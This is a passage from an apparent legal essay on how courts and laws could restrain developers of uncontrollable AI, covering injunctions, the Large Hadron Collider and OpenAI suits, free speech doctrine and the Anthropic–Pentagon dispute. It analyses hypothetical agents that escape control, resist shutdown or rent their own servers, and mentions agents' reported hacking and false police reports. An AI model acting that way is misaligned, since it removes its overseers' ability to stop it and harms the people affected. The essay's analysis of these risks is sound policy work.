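In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. As in a prosecution for recklessness, a company's own test results can count against it. This is worrying because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that relying on liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

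One reply is that strict liability weakens this incentive. If a developer must pay for an escape however careful it was, its test results can't make it liable by showing a lack of reasonable care, and finding the fault early could save it a great deal of money. This fits Weil's argument that developers know their systems best and will use that knowledge if they have to pay for the harm. But the punitive damages he proposes would bring back part of the problem, because the same test results could help a court decide how large the uninsurable risk had been.

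Another reply is that failing to test can be negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. If other leading developers test for escape, a company that doesn't will have to explain why. This argument is weaker for a new danger that nobody yet tests for.

Ramakrishnan prefers to keep negligence as the main rule, partly because it takes better account of the benefits that risky work brings to others. When a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, he would let the victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. Developers would then gain less from not knowing the risks, because the victim could rely on what the model did. He also wants regulators or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate risks properly, rather than leaving that choice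 to the company.

### The four factors for a preliminary injunction

A full trial can take years, so a plaintiff who fears an imminent release would ask for a *preliminary injunction*, which lasts until the court decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off California because they believed it harmed whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must show four things:

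1. They are likely to succeed in the lawsuit.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours them.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court said this standard was too lenient and lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged.

A plaintiff seeking an injunction against the small team could easily show that an escape would cause irreparable harm, since damages could not bring the agent back under control. It would be harder to show that the plaintiff is likely to be harmed. The plaintiff would also need a valid legal claim, and no law requires an off switch.

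The best claim might be *anticipatory nuisance*. A nuisance is an unreasonable interference with somebody's use of land or with a right shared by the public. Courts sometimes stop one before it begins. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a toxic waste site and dig up the waste, although none had yet escaped. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and experts expected the ground to sink.

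The Illinois judges had evidence about soil, tunnels and particular chemicals, but nobody has comparable evidence about what the small team's agent will do after it starts renting its own servers.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

A factory with a 60% chance of poisoning a well and killing ten people has an expected death toll of six. A laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million has an expected death toll of 1,000. If "likely" means more likely than not, only the harm from the factory meets the *Winter* test.

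A court could weigh the size of the loss against its probability. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Posner proposed granting a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

Judge Posner's formula favours a preliminary injunction when P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Suppose a laboratory's work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would cost $50 trillion, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. The plaintiff has a 20% chance of winning, and delay would cost the laboratory $5 billion. The formula favours the injunction, because 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion and 80% of $5 billion is only $4 billion. Posner used the formula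 for an ordinary business dispute, and a federal judge today would still have to apply *Winter*.

Justice Howard Ryan, who agreed with the result in *Wilsonville*, wrote separately that a severe harm should justify an injunction at a lower probability than a mild one. In the English case *Hooper v Rogers* (1975), a neighbour had dug into a slope, which threatened to undermine a farmhouse eventually. The Court of Appeal held that an injunction requires no fixed degree of probability and that the aim is justice between the parties.

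But a court that considered only expected loss would be easy to exploit. A one in a billion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths, which is worse than the factory's. Almost anyone can imagine a disaster with those odds, and it is hard to prove that the true odds are one in a trillion. Requiring that harm be likely protects useful projects from such arguments, but it also leaves courts unable to act on some small risks that are real.

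### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The nearest precedent is a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider, a machine on the border of France and Switzerland that smashes subatomic particles together. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider, suggesting three ways it could end the world, including a tiny black hole that would swallow the planet. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, had reviewed its safety and found no basis for concern.

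In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the plaintiffs relied on a law that requires an environmental study before any "major Federal action". The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because the American role in CERN's collider was too small. The US had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. The judge didn't decide whether the collider was safe, and said the political process was the place for that debate.

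Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case for a different reason, that he lacked *standing*, the right to bring a claim in federal court. To have standing, a plaintiff must face an actual or imminent injury, the defendant's conduct must be its cause, and a court order must be likely to help. The court held that Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". It added that the US government didn't control the collider, and that an order would have no effect on CERN, which wasn't properly before the court.

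CERN was also hard to sue elsewhere because it has immunity from court action in its member states, as MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) explained. Improbable Research's *Black holes and the law* (2010) quotes the law professor Eric Johnson as writing that "no court has braved the extreme factual terrain to reach the merits".

No judge said how probable the end of the world must be before a court may act to prevent it, or how to choose between experts who disagree about the risk. The appeals court's decision also isn't binding precedent.

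An AI case would differ from the CERN case in two important ways. The leading US-based developers control their own projects and have no immunity. Some AI companies' leaders have also publicly affirmed the danger, whereas CERN's experts denied it.

### Hunt's suit against OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, tried to use such statements in 2025 when he asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted better safeguards. In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he quoted Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but would create great companies in the meantime. Hunt conceded that Altman was "probably joking".

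In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that Hunt lacked standing. The judge cited the words "could", "may" and "potential" in his complaint and held that the harms weren't "certainly impending". The judge also found that the harms would affect Hunt no differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and that his expertise in AI safety didn't give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI wouldn't solve the problem either, because rivals with similar systems could carry on. The judge let Hunt refile most of his claims. In October he filed a new complaint and asked for an injunction, and OpenAI again replied that his fears weren't an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

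A plaintiff who can identify a specific danger can do much better. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would soon use it again to plan threats. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing. She could name the person who threatened her, and the order placed almost no burden on OpenAI.

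### What a declaration adds to the case for an injunction

The chance that the small team will injure a particular plaintiff is the product of three probabilities: that the team will release the agent, that the agent will work as planned, and that a working agent will injure the plaintiff. Suppose a judge would put these at 30%, 20% and 5% without the announcement, for an overall chance of 0.3%. If the announcement persuades the judge that the team is 95% likely to release the agent, the overall chance rises to 0.95%. Even certainty that the team will release it would raise the overall chance only to 1%.

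A declaration therefore removes one doubt that often defeats anticipatory claims, which is whether the defendant will really act, but it does little to resolve the other two. It would help a plaintiff more against a developer whose technology already works. If a company announced that it would rerun the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, with the same model and safeguards, Hugging Face could argue that another break-in was likely.

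A developer's public statement that it intends to build uncontrollable AI would be more useful to someone seeking an injunction if a law required an off switch, because courts can often stop a threatened breach of a statute without first predicting who will get hurt.

The essayist isn't going to build anything, so a judge could restrain only the writing, which would raise free speech problems.

### The 2026 suit to halt frontier AI

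On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. They want an order that would bar the companies from developing or deploying any AI more capable than their best systems on that date, and stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

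The complaint relies heavily on the defendants' words. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Altman's 2015 remark, without suggesting he might have been joking, and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These are predictions and admissions of risk, not statements of intent to build something uncontrollable. The complaint also lists recent incidents, such as an AI agent's alleged attempt to hack a university's digital library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

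The choice of a state court matters because federal standing rules don't bind California's courts, which also use a more flexible test for preliminary injunctions. The stronger the plaintiff's legal case, the less harm they have to show, and vice versa.

California's Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a year later the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't create federal standing by spending its own money. Suing five companies together partly answers the objection about rivals that counted against Hunt, though other developers,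 including those in China, could continue.

The Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage in" unfair competition, so it suits declarations of intent unusually well. But the proposed conduct must be unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Only one of the five, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, closely matches conduct that existing statutes prohibit. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

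Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks a freeze is much harder to justify. He objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. The breadth of the freeze is also a problem. A history of break-ins gives more support to an order against further break-ins, like the one that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology seeks against OpenAI, than to an order that would also stop a company from training a better model for reading X-rays. No court had ruled on the suit by mid-November.

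### Why a state attorney general has an easier case

A private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if it harms them differently from everyone else. That requirement is hard to meet when the alleged danger is that everyone will die. A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public and doesn't need to show a special injury.

Florida's attorney general has asked a court to make OpenAI end what the state calls a public nuisance and stop practices that it says break the state's consumer protection law. That law lets a court restrain anyone who is "likely to violate" it, so a company's stated plans could be direct evidence of a likely violation if carrying them out would be unfair or deceptive.

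A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Halting a leading developer's training could cost it billions. Judges sometimes ask public-interest groups for very little security, but a non-profit can't count on that. California exempts public authorities from the requirement, and the federal rules exempt the US government.

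A government's case can still fail if the harm it alleges is speculative. In 2026 a federal court dismissed the US government's attempt to block Hawaii's climate lawsuit against oil companies. Jones Day's *Federal Court Dismisses Government's Attempt to Block Hawaii's Climate Change Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the dismissal to the government's failure to show a concrete injury and to a theory of causation that depended on several layers of prediction. The Supreme Court held in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) that a federal agency seeking a preliminary injunction must meet the *Winter* test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise. ControlAI's draft bill would instead let a British minister issue suspension notices without going to a judge first.

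Florida's request for a court order against new models was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models makes immediate harm less likely, which weakens the case for an urgent order. But OpenAI can end the pause without anyone's approval, and Florida could argue that this is why the public needs an order.

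## Free speech limits

A law on declared intent to build uncontrollable AI could target the statement, the conduct that the statement reveals, or the code and models that the developer releases. American governments have the most power over conduct, such as training a model, and the least over statements, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution allows them to stop a founder from talking about a model only in a few situations. Code is harder to classify because the same program can inform a reader and operate a machine.

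### Incitement, threats and requests

American law lets governments punish some types of speech for their content, including incitement, threats, fraud and requests to commit a crime. The statement "I will build an AI that nobody can stop" doesn't normally fall into any of these categories.

Under the modern rule on incitement, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Ohio had convicted a Ku Klux Klan leader of advocating violence as a means of political reform after he told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

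Someone who tells an angry crowd outside a data centre to rush in and cut the cables could meet the legal test for incitement. An essayist who urges readers to build uncontrollable AI does not, because building it would take months and no law forbids it. A small team that announces its own plans to build such AI is even further from incitement, because it doesn't urge anyone else to act.

One reason for the imminence requirement is that when harm is not imminent, people have time to answer a bad argument before anyone acts on it. When the danger develops slowly, as with a project that takes a year, the authorities also have time to act against the project itself. If they lack the legal power to do so, the law on building AI has a gap that punishing speech would not fill.

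Threats are statements that seriously express an intent to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages, some telling her to die. Colorado convicted him without having to prove that he realised how she might take them. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution must show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others could regard his words as threatening violence and delivered them anyway. The statement "Nobody will be able to switch off our agent" is alarming but isn't a threat because it mentions no violence, unlike "Our agent will switch off your hospital's ventilators unless you pay us."

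Asking someone to commit a crime also falls outside First Amendment protection, but only if the request is fairly specific. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from non-citizens by falsely promising that adults could gain citizenship through adoption. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might have covered someone who simply told a relative to stay. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist particular acts that they know are illegal. A court would probably read a ban on "encouraging" uncontrollable AI just as narrowly.

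The Court in *Hansen* also left open whether a government can punish someone for soliciting a civil violation. That matters here because the American AI safety laws now in force mostly carry civil penalties.

If uncontrollable AI were banned, a developer would have no free speech right to advertise it for sale. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), the Supreme Court let a city stop a newspaper from running help-wanted advertisements in separate columns for men and women, because the job discrimination they promoted was illegal. If a developer only described a plan to build such AI and offered nothing to anyone, the description would usually still be protected, although prosecutors could use it as evidence under *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*.

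### A publisher that conceded its intent

A speaker's intent can remove free speech protection from technical instructions. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired Perry in order to inherit the boy's money. Perry had followed advice from *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises, and the victims' families sued Paladin.

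Paladin believed the First Amendment protected it whatever its intentions. To get a quick ruling, it agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court sent the case back for trial. The court held that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions that a publisher supplies in order to help people commit murder. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

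The concession made *Rice* an unusually easy case. The judges also thought a jury could infer the same intent from the book's contents and marketing. They distinguished this from merely foreseeing that someone may misuse a published work. For example, the publisher of a chemistry textbook surely knows that it could help a poisoner, but that knowledge alone does not show an intent to help one.

If the essayist wrote a manual on removing shutdown commands from AI agents, *Rice* would not apply today, because following the manual would be lawful. After a ban, the essayist's purpose would matter a great deal. A preface telling readers to use the manual to break the law would resemble Paladin's concession, but a security researcher could publish many of the same details to help others detect tampering.

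### Speech that is part of a crime

Some speech loses protection because it helps carry out a crime. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice sellers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop supplying non-union sellers. If the company had agreed, it would have broken Missouri's law against restraining trade. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing, which it treated as an integral part of illegal conduct.

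Free speech rights don't protect speech that is integral to a crime, which is why conspirators can't claim a right to agree on a robbery. If a law banned releasing uncontrollable AI, it would cover a manager who typed "release it now" in the company's chat. But the crime must consist of something more than the speech, so a legislature can't ban praise of machine succession and then defend the ban by calling the praise integral to that crime.

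Governments have much more freedom to regulate building uncontrollable AI than declaring an intent to build it, even when the developer builds it to make a point. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a man who had burned his military draft card in protest argued that the burning was speech. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had a substantial reason, unrelated to suppressing his message, to preserve the cards, and the law restricted no more expression than necessary. A developer who built an unstoppable agent to protest regulation could lose a free speech defense for the same reasons.

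A law can make intent part of an offence, as the law of attempt does. But a law would be much harder to defend if it banned unstoppable agents only when their builders had said machines should replace people, because two developers could release identical agents and only the one who had voiced the disfavoured opinion would be guilty.

### Code and orders against publishing

A *prior restraint* is an order or licensing rule that stops someone from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

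In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a court to block a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

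Unlike most judges in the injunction cases, Warren was willing to act on a small chance of an enormous loss. But no appeals court reviewed his reasoning, and his order became useless once the information was public. An order to stop a developer from publishing dangerous model weights would have the same problem, since one leaked copy would defeat it.

Courts have considered how these rules apply to software since the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government classified as a munition, so he needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed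 its rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore isn't binding, although people often cite it as if it were.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is firmer authority. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It also said the government could consider what the code does.

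That qualification decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD at the click of a mouse, not any idea it expressed, so the court applied *intermediate scrutiny*. Under this test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

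In 2013 the company Defense Distributed posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, and the State Department told it to take them down. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit voted two to one not to let it repost the files while the case continued. The court reasoned that waiting would harm the company only temporarily, while reposted files would stay online forever even if the company lost. The federal government settled in 2018, before the courts had made a final ruling on whether the files were protected speech.

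The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would help a government that wanted to keep model weights offline during a lawsuit. The government would still have to show a danger serious enough to justify the delay, and the developer would argue that a year's delay matters a great deal because AI advances quickly.

### Whether model weights are speech

The best argument that model weights are speech is that researchers publish them for other researchers to study, test and adapt. People can't understand the numbers by looking at them, but the same is true of the groove in a vinyl record, and the First Amendment protects music. Interpretability researchers can also extract some information from weights about how a model works. A ban on publishing weights would stop that research as well as the misuse.

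But nobody writes weights the way Bernstein wrote his program. Training sets billions of numbers, and even the developer can't explain what most of them mean. The *Bernstein* panel limited its reasoning to source code because people use source code to communicate with one another. Most people download weights to run the model, just as most people download a spreadsheet program to do calculations.

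A court following *Corley* could accept that publishing weights has some expressive value and still apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the model does. A ban on publishing models that, in tests, had copied themselves to other people's computers would have a fair chance of surviving, but a ban on publishing any weights at all would have a much smaller one, because it would also cover models that can only identify birdsong. Banning a model because it criticised the government would trigger *strict scrutiny*, which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule.

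A licensing scheme for publishing model weights would also need procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and to prove that the film was unprotected, with prompt review by a court. If judges applied those rules to weights, a regulator could not treat its own missed deadline as a refusal, even if doing so might make sense for safety.

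An order that bars a small team from running its agent would not stop the team from publishing a description of it. Lawyers would argue over whether the order covers code that both explains the agent and launches it.

### The Pentagon excludes Anthropic

In 2026 two courts considered whether the government had punished the AI developer Anthropic for its views. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military could use its AI. The constitutional rule against such punishment would also protect a developer who declared an intent to build uncontrollable AI, though that position is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's.

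American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon nonetheless awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". It agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

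On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even for non-military work.

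The Pentagon issued formal designations in early March under two procurement laws that have different routes for judicial review. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in a federal trial court in California and one in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### One court finds retaliation

To prove retaliation in the California court, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

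On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on this claim and most of the others. An official had written in the Pentagon's memorandum that the risk increased when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone treating them as a security risk. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was a saboteur.

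The government had feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it. Gellis and Masnick, in *supply chain risk*, report that Lin permanently blocked the measures and set the designation aside. But she said the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI supplier.

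### Another court upholds a parallel exclusion

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law by a 2–1 vote. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Negotiations also continued after Amodei published an article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after the company refused a contract term, so Katsas concluded that the "nub of this dispute was contractual".

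According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without any bad motive, because the statute's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She did not reach the free speech question.

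The rulings do not directly conflict on the statutes. Lin applied a narrower definition of supply chain risk, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that definition. She was also reviewing much harsher measures, including a ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which looks like a punishment. But the courts did disagree about why the Pentagon had turned against the company. Calvert (2026) wrote in April, in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, that Anthropic's free speech claim rested on being punished both for expressing its positions and for sticking to them. Lin gave more weight to the company's public expression, while Katsas gave more weight to its refusal to give way.

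The timeline supports Katsas's view of why the relationship broke down, since the Pentagon had tolerated years of advocacy. It explains much less about why officials responded so severely when they could have bought from another supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the full court would probably grant the petition, because the court had reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition had been made public by then, so the exclusion remained in force.

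### When officials act on a developer's views

Under either ruling, an agency could refuse to buy the small team's agent because it has no off switch. The announcement would only be how the agency learned of the defect. The agency would have a free speech problem if the team had added an off switch and officials still rejected the agent because the team's founder kept mocking safety rules in the newspapers.

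Many real decisions would fall between these two. As with licence applicants, officials would be safest asking the developer to meet a specific requirement and acting only if it refuses. Courts will look at the timing and at internal memoranda, and a memorandum that complains about press coverage would greatly help the developer's case.

But officials could abuse this method by turning a disagreement into a contract term and then punishing a company that refuses it. Henderson worried that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Supreme Court set one limit in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), when it held that the government could not require American health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in order to receive money to fight HIV. By the same reasoning, a research grant could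 require an off switch but probably could not require the developer to profess that humans should always control machines.

Officials also can't pressure private companies into punishing speakers for them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court let the NRA pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its advocacy. An official who threatened to investigate cloud companies unless they closed the essayist's account would risk a similar claim.

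### Article 10 in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression in the UK and 45 other countries. It covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", as the European Court of Human Rights put it in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). But a government can restrict expression if it can show that the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a listed aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and is necessary in a democratic society. In practice, the last condition means the restriction must meet a pressing need and be proportionate to it.

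Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives governments more room to restrict speech than *Brandenburg* does. In *Zana v Turkey* (1997), a former mayor had told journalists that he supported the PKK, an armed Kurdish group, though not its massacres. Turkey imprisoned him for the statement. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, partly because the interview had coincided with PKK attacks on civilians in the region. An American court would probably have protected the interview because he had not called for imminent lawless action.

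In Britain, section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that the public would be likely to understand as encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. The encouragement can be indirect, such as praise for a past attack that readers would take as an example to follow. If somebody sabotaged a power grid to advance machine succession and an essayist celebrated the attack as a model for others, the essayist could be guilty in Britain but probably not in the US. Calling for uncontrollable AI without calling for terrorism would not be an offence in either country.

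Article 10 permits prior restraints but requires judges to examine them very carefully. In the 1980s the British government obtained orders stopping newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. In *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court accepted the orders for the period before the book came out in the US, but not afterwards, when its contents were no longer secret. A British court might therefore stop the small team from publishing dangerous weights, but it might have to lift the order if copies appeared abroad.

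The remedy also differs. An American court can refuse to enforce a statute that violates the First Amendment, whereas a British court that found ControlAI's proposed offences incompatible with Article 10 could only declare them incompatible and leave Parliament to decide whether to change them.

### The right to compute

Some American states have begun to protect the use of computers as well as speech. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, was the first such law. The act requires any state or local restriction on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar one.

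This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies even to conduct that expresses nothing. If a Montana county tried to stop the small team from renting computers because its website frightened people, the team could rely on the Act without arguing that its agent was speech. The county would need evidence that the agent was dangerous and that a narrower measure, such as requiring a shutdown command, would not be enough.

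The Act is a limited obstacle to a ban. It protects only lawful purposes, so it would not protect conduct that a valid law had made a crime, although a developer could still argue that the new law failed the test. Montana's legislature could also amend the Act, and federal law would override it. The Act already addresses the risk of giving AI control of critical infrastructure by requiring whoever deploys such a system to develop a risk management policy.

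### The three cases

The essayist has the strongest free speech protection, and in the US a ban on uncontrollable AI would barely reduce it. The essayist could still argue that the ban was wrong and that readers should want machines to succeed them. The protection would end if the essayist asked a particular engineer to break the ban, or supplied instructions meant to help people break it.

A judge who wanted to stop the small team would do better to prohibit the release of the agent than to take down the website. The website warns the public and the authorities about what the team is doing, and removing it would leave the agent just as hard to stop. If the team also released the agent's weights to the public, the judge would have to decide how much free speech protection the weights have.

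The large company's warnings that it may lose control are speech on a matter of public concern. If a minister cancelled its contracts because the warnings embarrassed the government, the company could allege retaliation and cite Lin's ruling. Its claim would be much weaker if the minister had asked it to prove that it could shut its models down and it had replied that it could not.

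## Enforcement against small actors

The small team in the invented cases has made the plainest declaration and would be the hardest of the three to stop. It falls below the size thresholds in AI safety laws. Its members may use pseudonyms, live abroad and own almost nothing, and they can build their agent from someone else's open weights. The same facts help explain why small developers make the boldest declarations. Four people with rented servers may gain some publicity from a boast and lose nothing, while a large company has to worry about its investors and regulators.

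### How fast the costs are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a research summary for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of running an AI that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

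Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what an agent can do alone. One reader commented under the article that the cost of finished, checked work probably falls much more slowly, because somebody has to catch the mistakes. An agent that must earn its own rent would have the same problem.

Training a model is a separate cost, and the thresholds in AI laws mostly depend on the computing power used for training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The time a capability takes to pass below a threshold is then

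years = log(computing power needed at first ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly fall)

The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose that a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It is above the American threshold of 10²⁶ and the EU's usual threshold of 10²⁵, but other developers could later produce the same capability with less:

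| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until below 10²⁶ | Time until below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years 4 months | 5 years 8 months |
| 10-fold | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |
| 50-fold | 5 months | 1 year |

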